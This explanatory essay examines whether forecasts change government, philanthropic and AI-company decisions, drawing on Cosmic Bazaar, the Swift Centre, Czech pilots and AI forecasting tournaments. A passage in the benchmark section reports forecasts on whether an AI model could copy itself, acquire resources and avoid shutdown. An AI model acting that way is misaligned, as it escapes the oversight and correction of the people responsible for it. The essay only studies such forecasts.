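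Ciocca and colleagues recommended Cosmic Bazaar as an example for the United States. Their evidence was mostly about participation, including 19,000 forecasts by November 2021. They thought drawing on so many departments probably made the forecasts more accurate, but they gave no accuracy figures. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so forecasters were "incredibly accurate". However, the top 20 of 1,300 people ranked by accuracy would look impressive even if much of the ranking were due to luck.

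### What became of Cosmic Bazaar

The platform was still active in February 2023, when it had 2,000 members, according to INFER. The two platforms agreed to ask their forecasters the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. INFER closed that set of questions on 1 January 2024.

In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform, to be used for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice only invited companies to express an interest, and it didn't mention Cosmic Bazaar. The department may have wanted new software for a platform it was still running, or a replacement for one it had already shut.

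James Newport, the executive director of the Swift Centre, wrote in 2026 that Britain had closed its internal forecasting market. Newport almost certainly meant Cosmic Bazaar, although it was a poll rather than a market. Newport gave no date or reason, and the Cabinet Office doesn't appear to have announced a closure or a contract with a new supplier. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had found the forecasts useless or the platform had lost its budget.

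### A Treasury official's diagnosis

Newport, a former senior policy adviser at the Treasury, led the team responsible for its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. Newport has since run forecasting workshops for several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Newport's essay on why forecasts go unused was one of the winners of a prize run by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, which announced the results in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*.

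The essay criticises forecasters for spending weeks perfecting the wording of a question and much less time finding out what an organisation is struggling with. Senior officials often can't say which risks they should be watching. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, told Newport that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

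Forecasters have looked for ways to connect the vague questions officials ask with precise ones a crowd can answer. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, described one to The Economist. Suppose a minister wants to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, and puts the chance at 30%. Forecasters estimate that China has a 10% chance of seizing an island in the South China Sea this year if it is becoming more aggressive, and a 2% chance if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) A seizure would raise the minister's estimate to 68%, but a year without one would lower it only to 28%. The minister will probably learn little from this one question, so forecasters need a cluster of related ones. Somebody would still have to work out what Britain should do differently if the estimate rose to 68%.

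Before a percentage reaches the minister, it also has to pass through senior officials and the minister's private office, the small team that manages the minister's papers and diary. Newport expects them to send a raw percentage back as too technical, and recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. Most of the American officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they wanted percentages, and one preferred them rounded to the nearest five. Both accounts could be true, because the Americans were policy experts and former analysts describing what they would like to receive, while Newport was describing politicians and the people who decide what politicians read.

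Taking out the number can change the decision. In the earlier flood example, the barriers were worth putting up if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Suppose an official reports a 15% chance, the private office changes this to "unlikely", and the minister leaves the barriers in storage. An official who expects this edit can compare the forecast with the 10% threshold first and write that the risk is high enough to justify the barriers, so that the minister can make the right decision without seeing the probability.

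Newport would count a better-reasoned memo as a success even if the final advice stayed the same. This standard is fair only if a different forecast would have led to different advice.

Another insider, Laura Gilbert, formerly of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, describes an obstacle more like the ones Hanson found in companies. Policy experts had dismissed her team's models. In a talk reported in *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), she concluded that experts often rely on their own confidence rather than on how accurate they have been. Officials are also short of time. *Rapid policy making* (Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin, 2025) describes the challenges civil servants face when they work on urgent priorities that fall short of a crisis. An official in that position may ignore a relevant forecast because it arrives late.

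Newport's most bitter complaint is about funding. Funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting platforms and long research reports, but most of the dozens of officials Newport asked about the reports laughed and said they had no time to read them. Others had never heard of the platforms. The Bank of England and the training team for Britain's 50,000 policy officials both wanted forecasting workshops, but Newport couldn't raise the money to provide them, or even to cover the six months it would have taken to get through procurement.

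The Swift Centre competes for the same grants, so Newport has an interest in this argument. The argument would also be more convincing with an example of a workshop that changed a decision. Newport reports "record-breaking engagement" with the Swift Centre's research into what blocks forecasting, but engagement measures participation, much like Cosmic Bazaar's count of 1,300 forecasters.

### Forty points apart

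Newport thinks the main benefit of stating probabilities comes when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. For example, two officials might agree that a supplier of hospital equipment "could well" fail this year, but when a colleague asks them for numbers, one says 30% and the other 70%. One of them may know about a large loan that falls due in June, or one may mean bankruptcy and the other any missed delivery. They probably would not have discovered this difference if they had used only words.

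On this view, forecasters who compete for slightly better Brier scores are working on the wrong problem, because officials rarely care about a few percentage points. But whether a gap between two estimates matters also depends on the threshold for acting. If finding a second supplier is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, both officials should recommend it, and they can settle their disagreement later. If the threshold is 50%, they need to settle it before they write their advice.

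Someone also has to check the numbers against outcomes. If nobody does, an official who wants a second supplier can say 70% just to strengthen their case, and the gap then reflects a bargaining position rather than a difference in belief. Manifund agreed with Newport that decision-makers think in very different terms from forecasters, but said that any forecasting platform needs a culture that prizes accuracy. Newport seems to accept most of this, and has argued in discussion of the essay that checking forecasts against outcomes gives people the right incentives and makes decisions harder to manipulate.

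A team could keep score of its forecasts in a spreadsheet, without a large platform. Suppose one official gives a 30% chance to each of ten unrelated events, another gives each a 70% chance, and the true chance of each is 30%. The second official has a 30% chance of getting the better Brier score on any single event, but only about a 5% chance over all ten.

Cosmic Bazaar also exposed disagreements, but its users were anonymous and often had no part in the decision. Colleagues in a meeting can act on what they learn from each other. However, a junior official may not want to be seen giving an estimate 40 points away from the boss's, so it would help if everyone wrote theirs down before anyone spoke.

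### From spotting an issue to carrying out a decision

Newport divides a typical central government decision into eight steps in the Swift Centre's *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identification | Someone notices an issue |
| Oxygen | Campaigners, researchers or companies draw attention to it |
| Monitoring | Officials start following it and discuss whether to escalate it |
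| Escalation | Officials write to senior leaders about it |
| Steer | Leaders tell officials to ignore it, monitor it or bring options |
| Advice | Officials set out options and recommend one |
| Decision | The leader chooses |
| Implementation | Officials draft a law, build a business case or start a consultation |

Forecasts usually enter near the top of this table. A public tournament or a long report can identify an issue or give it oxygen, and the Mozambique question seems to have reached monitoring. Newport, writing about AI safety, says most work in that field also goes into identification and oxygen. Newport would rather go straight to advice, or even implementation, by giving officials a finished recommendation or a drafted law. A policy official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. According to the Swift Centre, a finished document also avoids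 the misunderstandings that arise when an idea passes from one step to the next.

In Newport's view, policy advice rests on predictions of what the future will probably be like and how the proposed policy would change it. Advisers seldom make either prediction explicit. Predicting a policy's effect is harder, as in the earlier example of sanctions. Forecasts at the advice step are therefore more relevant than those at the start, but harder to get right and to check.

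Skipping steps has its own risk. If no minister has asked for options, a finished recommendation answers a question nobody in office has asked, and Newport criticises forecasters for doing this. Newport does accept that some earlier work is needed to get a hearing. And if senior officials don't know which risks to watch, they need help identifying them, though Newport thinks too much of the effort already goes into that.

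### The AI policy competition

The Swift Centre tried this approach in a competition it launched in February 2026. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts for the following 18 to 24 months, with detailed reasoning. They covered the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological threats. Each entrant chose one forecast and wrote advice for the relevant Secretary of State, using a four-page template based on what British ministers receive. The advice had to set out up to three options and recommend one. Entrants could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

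The competition drew 29 submissions, including advice on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. Judges from Britain and the United States graded them, and the Swift Centre planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers. Its account of the results doesn't mention a minister who had asked for the advice or a decision that followed it.

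The competition was partly meant to give newcomers to AI policy some practice, and it probably did. It couldn't show how much the advice depended on the forecasts, because everyone who chose a given subject received the same forecast. A future competition could easily test this by using a fictional scenario and giving half the entrants a forecast of 10% and the other half a forecast of 60%. If both groups recommended much the same policies, the forecast would have had little effect on the advice.

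### Czech officials' own questions

The Czech pilot FORPOL based its questions on what officials wanted to know. Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran it with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. According to Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, 16 public institutions and ministerial departments helped write almost all of the pilot's 54 questions. The project covered subjects such as the demand for teachers, the fading of covid-19 and the future of industry, and avoided foreign policy and intelligence.

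Staff first met several times with each partner to find out what it needed and how it might use a forecast. They then put two to four questions on each topic to the forecasters, who discussed them for three weeks. Afterwards, Czech Priorities gave the partner a written report with the probabilities and the reasoning, and tried to arrange another meeting to discuss what to do with the findings.

This design should have solved the problem of irrelevant questions, but only about a quarter of even the promising leads completed the process, so finding interested officials wasn't the main difficulty. Czech Priorities says a handful of partners acted on the reports. One report was about redesigning debt relief, in a country where about 6% of people are in arrears. Another gave the Slovak finance ministry probabilities for extreme economic outcomes, which it wanted for checking its own judgments.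 Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their wider policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

Forecasts were more useful when they fed into analysis or strategy already under way. Partners who chose a topic because it would be generally useful, or would support their case, usually didn't have enough reason to act on the answer. Czech Priorities also warns that officials may be put off forecasting altogether if they spend hours helping to write questions and then have no immediate use for the answers.

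Officials don't want probabilities in just one chapter of a long policy document because it looks inconsistent, so Czech Priorities suggests choosing issues that will have their own document. Partners liked getting three to ten pages of reasoning and context with a handful of forecasts. Having well-known experts' names on a report did little to increase partners' own trust in it, but helped when they showed it to colleagues unfamiliar with forecasting. Staff sometimes drafted the emails for partners to send.

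Many of the questions that suited officials were difficult for the forecasters because they were long-term or very specialised, and the number of people active each week fell from about 160 to about 40. Czech Priorities therefore planned to use short, attractive questions to find talented forecasters, and to give the officials' questions to a separate panel of proven forecasters. This plan is close to Michael Story's view that tournaments are mainly good for finding people to consult later.

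The think tank's best example of a forecast in use dates from before the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely quoted estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' answers to create scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and built these into a joint study with PAQ Research. Several ministries used the study to design support for housing, education and employment. More than 430,000 people came. The ministries would presumably have revised their plans anyway as the refugees arrived, but the forecast gave them a chance to start earlier. It also suited the decision unusually well, because every extra thousand refugees meant more beds and school places, so a better estimate was useful whatever the number.

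## Forecasts in AI policy and philanthropy

Much of the charitable money for forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramov, who once topped the rankings on the prediction market Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on the field. Other causes they support have gotten hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria. Abramov knows of no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about anything comparable, and suspects that the funding continues because people in the movement enjoy forecasting.

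The total is uncertain. Abramov listed the Swift Centre among the groups that received millions, then agreed to correct this when the Centre replied that it earned most of its income from clients. One defender of the field put spending by its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at about $50 million over nearly a decade, while another commenter put it at $15.9 million for 2025 alone. Abramov's argument doesn't depend much on which figure is right, since even $50 million is a lot to spend without a visible result.

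Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Rosenberg, Philip Tetlock and others. Rosenberg replied that there are results but most of them are confidential. Rosenberg said the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. The public evidence Rosenberg gave mostly showed attention to the institute's work, such as citations in the International AI Safety Report and the New York Times, and presentations to the Congressional Budget Office.

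As one commenter objected, a citation doesn't show that a forecast changed a decision, or that the change was an improvement. Rosenberg accepted this, and said the institute had shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge. Abramov offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the evidence, and suggested estimating what each decision was worth and how much more likely the forecasts had made it.

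Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. That seems right, but it gives a donor no reason to choose forecasting over those other kinds of research. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%, and saw little point in paying for more precision. But when the grantmaker investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed mainly valued the work of choosing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, and treated good forecasts as a by-product.

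### From a tournament to a call for benchmarks

Rosenberg's best public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and had them try to change each other's minds. According to Rosenberg, they expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that models would score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Their forecasts also showed that their disagreements weren't about progress on these tests. Rosenberg says the institute heard that these findings contributed to a funder's decision in November 2023 to call for better benchmarks.

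Open Philanthropy's own text supports the point about disagreement. It argued that existing benchmarks could not settle how much AI agents would soon be able to do, because almost none of them measured the long, open-ended tasks that make up real jobs. It cited the tournament in a footnote. The most worried third of participants gave a median estimate of 7.5% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best scores in 2030 to be about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores that high would leave little room for improvement, but Open Philanthropy didn't mention this saturation when it cited the tournament.

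If both camps expect the same score, neither has a reason to change its mind when the score arrives. A follow-up study found that the camps disagreed much more about whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The worried camp's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. An onlooker who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right should become 97% confident in the worried camp if evaluators reach that conclusion, and 42% confident if they don't.

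The call led to $25 million in grants. A companion call, Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, led to another $2 million. It cited the tournament as an example of what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. The funder was especially interested in forecasts of AI's effects conditional on particular benchmark scores. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, later ran a small, similar pilot with the institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how far AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions.

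This is better evidence than a citation, because the funder spent money and explained why. It doesn't show that the funder would have acted differently without the tournament. The call also relied on published criticism of benchmarks and on informal conversations with many AI researchers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, commented on a draft, so these forecasters had much easier access to the decision than most do. The tournament helped the funder by showing that the two camps agreed about test scores, which would have been just as helpful if both were wrong.

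### How far forecasters underestimated AI

Both groups were too cautious. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
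|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models explains all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and combining their forecasts didn't clearly beat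 it either.

The tournament's organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and those views were close to zero.

Rosenberg admits to being "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel on AI and hopes to identify its most accurate members. Identifying them could matter because the panel is divided. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming benchmark by 2030, well above the median forecast.

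The panel as a whole may still be too cautious. In April and May 2026, members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

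Policymakers therefore had some reason to distrust these forecasts. Whether the errors would have led them to a bad decision depends on how high a probability they needed before acting. Suppose the olympiad result had been a dangerous capability, and the losses from being caught without safeguards were 20 times the expense of preparing them early. Preparing would then make sense at any probability above 5%. A company would have been ready if it believed the experts' 8.6%, but not if it believed the superforecasters' 2.3%.

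### Scaling policies and rules set in advance

AI companies face roughly similar choices in their scaling policies, which set the safeguards required for stronger models. Rosenberg can't give details but believes the institute's forecasts have affected important decisions in this area, mainly its forecasts of how much AI raises the risk of biological and cyber attacks and which safeguards would reduce it. The Swift Centre also says it has worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but it doesn't name the decisions.

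One sceptic thought the companies ignore these policies when profit is at stake, and would have behaved the same way without the institute. They also feared that superforecasters, who gave human extinction from AI a very low probability in the tournament, might have weakened the policies. Rosenberg answered that the work so far dealt with biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists mostly agree. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

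Companies have good reasons to keep such work private, so the lack of detail doesn't count against Rosenberg's claim. But without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast led a company to add a safeguard or supported a plan it already had. They would need to know what the company intended before it saw the forecast and what number would have changed its plans. A company could probably publish both without revealing anything dangerous.

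A rule that ties a forecast to an action would settle the second point in advance. The Red Cross, for example, releases money once a flood forecast passes a set level. The closest equivalent in AI regulation is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will develop a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on outside forecasts.

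The Code therefore requires forecasts, but its safeguards depend mainly on the tier a model has reached, not on the forecast date. Companies must also act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This duty ties action more closely to a forecast, but the Code does not set a probability at which it begins, so a company can dispute whether it applies.

The companies' own frameworks have mostly tied safeguards to tests. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, staff made informal forecasts of whether a model's test results would improve before the next full round of testing. These forecasts informed a decision in which Anthropic had to treat the model as having reached a dangerous level unless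 it could make the case that the model was far enough below it. Neither company set a probability that would trigger a safeguard. Rules based on test results are easier to enforce than rules based on forecasts, but a company may need months to build a safeguard, and a test doesn't provide that much warning.

### A closed fund and an essay prize

Coefficient Giving could judge better than most whether forecasts had been useful, because it had funded the field and commissioned the institute's research for its own grant decisions. On 25 February 2026, it updated its call for proposals, *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning*, to announce that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to give $8 million to $10 million through the call but now expected to support fewer projects. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting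 grants through other funds, including one for AI.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. It may have lost confidence in the field, or it may have preferred to have its AI staff choose AI forecasting projects. One commenter on Abramov's essay welcomed the change because forecasting grants would now presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants. Abramov was also glad, but still expected at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

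The funder already knew relevance was a problem. In its last call, it observed that a candidate's chance of winning could rise from 45% to 60% without clear policy implications for most people. It asked instead for forecasts that could guide action, such as forecasts of emissions under a particular carbon tax.

A few weeks later, in *Manifund Essay Prize*, Austin (2026) offered $500 and a conference ticket for the best essay on how to turn forecasts into better decisions, and remarked that effective altruists didn't seem to be doing this. Manifund's winners included James Newport's essay on what officials need. Abramov's essay also won, although the judge disagreed with it and thought the fund's closure had made it redundant.

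Another winner, Grayson, proposed using election forecasts to direct political donations, and estimated that it would have cost $50 million to move Pennsylvania's 2024 Senate race from a 51% chance to a safer one. For donors who found that too expensive, Grayson suggested primaries that attract less attention. Campaign donors are among the few people to whom the difference between 45% and 60% could matter, since money has more effect in a close race. But they also need to know how many votes their money will gain, which a forecast of the odds of winning doesn't include.

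A fourth winner, Mohamed, looked at what businesses already pay for. Simile, which simulates how people will behave, raised $100 million in February 2026 and has simulated where to put products on the shelves of 9,000 CVS stores. Mantic, which sells probabilities, had raised $4 million. Mohamed attributes the difference to Simile presenting its product as a way of making decisions. A retailer can at least test a layout in some stores and compare sales, though Simile's funding doesn't show that its simulations lead to better layouts.

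### What cheap AI forecasters change

Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Users could then ask the exact question they care about, upload confidential documents and get a full explanation. AI could also forecast the thousands of conditional questions needed to find those that divide people, such as the one about self-copying models, a task that would bore human forecasters.

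AI forecasts look accurate enough for this to be a serious prospect. Metaculus regularly compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. A year later the gap had almost closed, with 173 bots forecasting on 297 questions. Individual AI systems have also become competitive. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a Metaculus Cup in which an AI came third behind two people. He considered people and AI systems roughly level, because luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions.

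The Forecasting Research Institute's own comparison is more disputed. Its paper *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. One made by Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

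On the market questions, the systems can see the current price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, points out in *Not So Fast* that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found none that demonstrably beat the price, after allowing for the few that would do so by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

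An AI can forecast accurately by copying a good market price, but a decision-maker can read that price without help. Rosenberg most wants AI forecasts about companies' confidential plans and the effects of untried policies, which usually have no market price to copy. The market results are therefore a poor guide to how accurate those forecasts will be.

Lowering the price of a forecast helps only if the forecast has some value to the buyer. In the earlier flood example, the forecast was too expensive for the first manager at a price of 3 but would be well worth buying at a hundredth of that, while the second manager would gain nothing from it at any price.

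AI also does not give an organisation an office responsible for checking forecasts and acting on them, which the American intelligence market lacked. It may ease the politics a little, because a manager can consult an AI system privately, without a public ranking in which junior staff come out ahead. But the manager can also keep rewording the question until the answer is welcome. AI might help most with making forecasts relevant to decisions. Coefficient Giving wanted to fund tools that break a vague question, such as what the overall effect of a policy will be, into parts that forecasters can answer, though someone would still have to decide what to do about the answers.

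FutureSearch has tried applying AI forecasts to the choice of which AI safety projects to fund. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that relied on the project's work and required significant commitment. For a campaign group, this could be a member of parliament signing a public statement, and for a maker of testing tools, an AI company using the tools in an official evaluation. FutureSearch accepts that such uptake isn't the same as impact, but it is a more demanding test than citations. The institute's tournament would probably pass it because of the benchmark grants.

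### The missing trials

In the debate over Abramov's essay, the economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, gave one of the clearest examples of forecasts being used. Researchers planning an experiment decide how many participants to recruit based on how large an effect they expect. If they expect an effect half as large, they need about four times as many people. As with the Czech refugee estimates, a more accurate forecast is useful whether it turns out high or low. Vivalt now uses forecasts for this purpose in every experiment. In Vivalt's research, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the rest by about 60%, leaving roughly a sixth of the original error.

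Vivalt also thought that the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them, and knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but was planning one. A simple version would give forecasts to a random half of a group of officials facing similar choices, and compare what the two halves decide. If both halves made the same decisions, the officials given forecasts might have ignored useful information, or the forecasts might have been useless to them. The researchers could tell which by asking all the officials beforehand what probability would change their decision, then checking whether the forecasts had crossed it.
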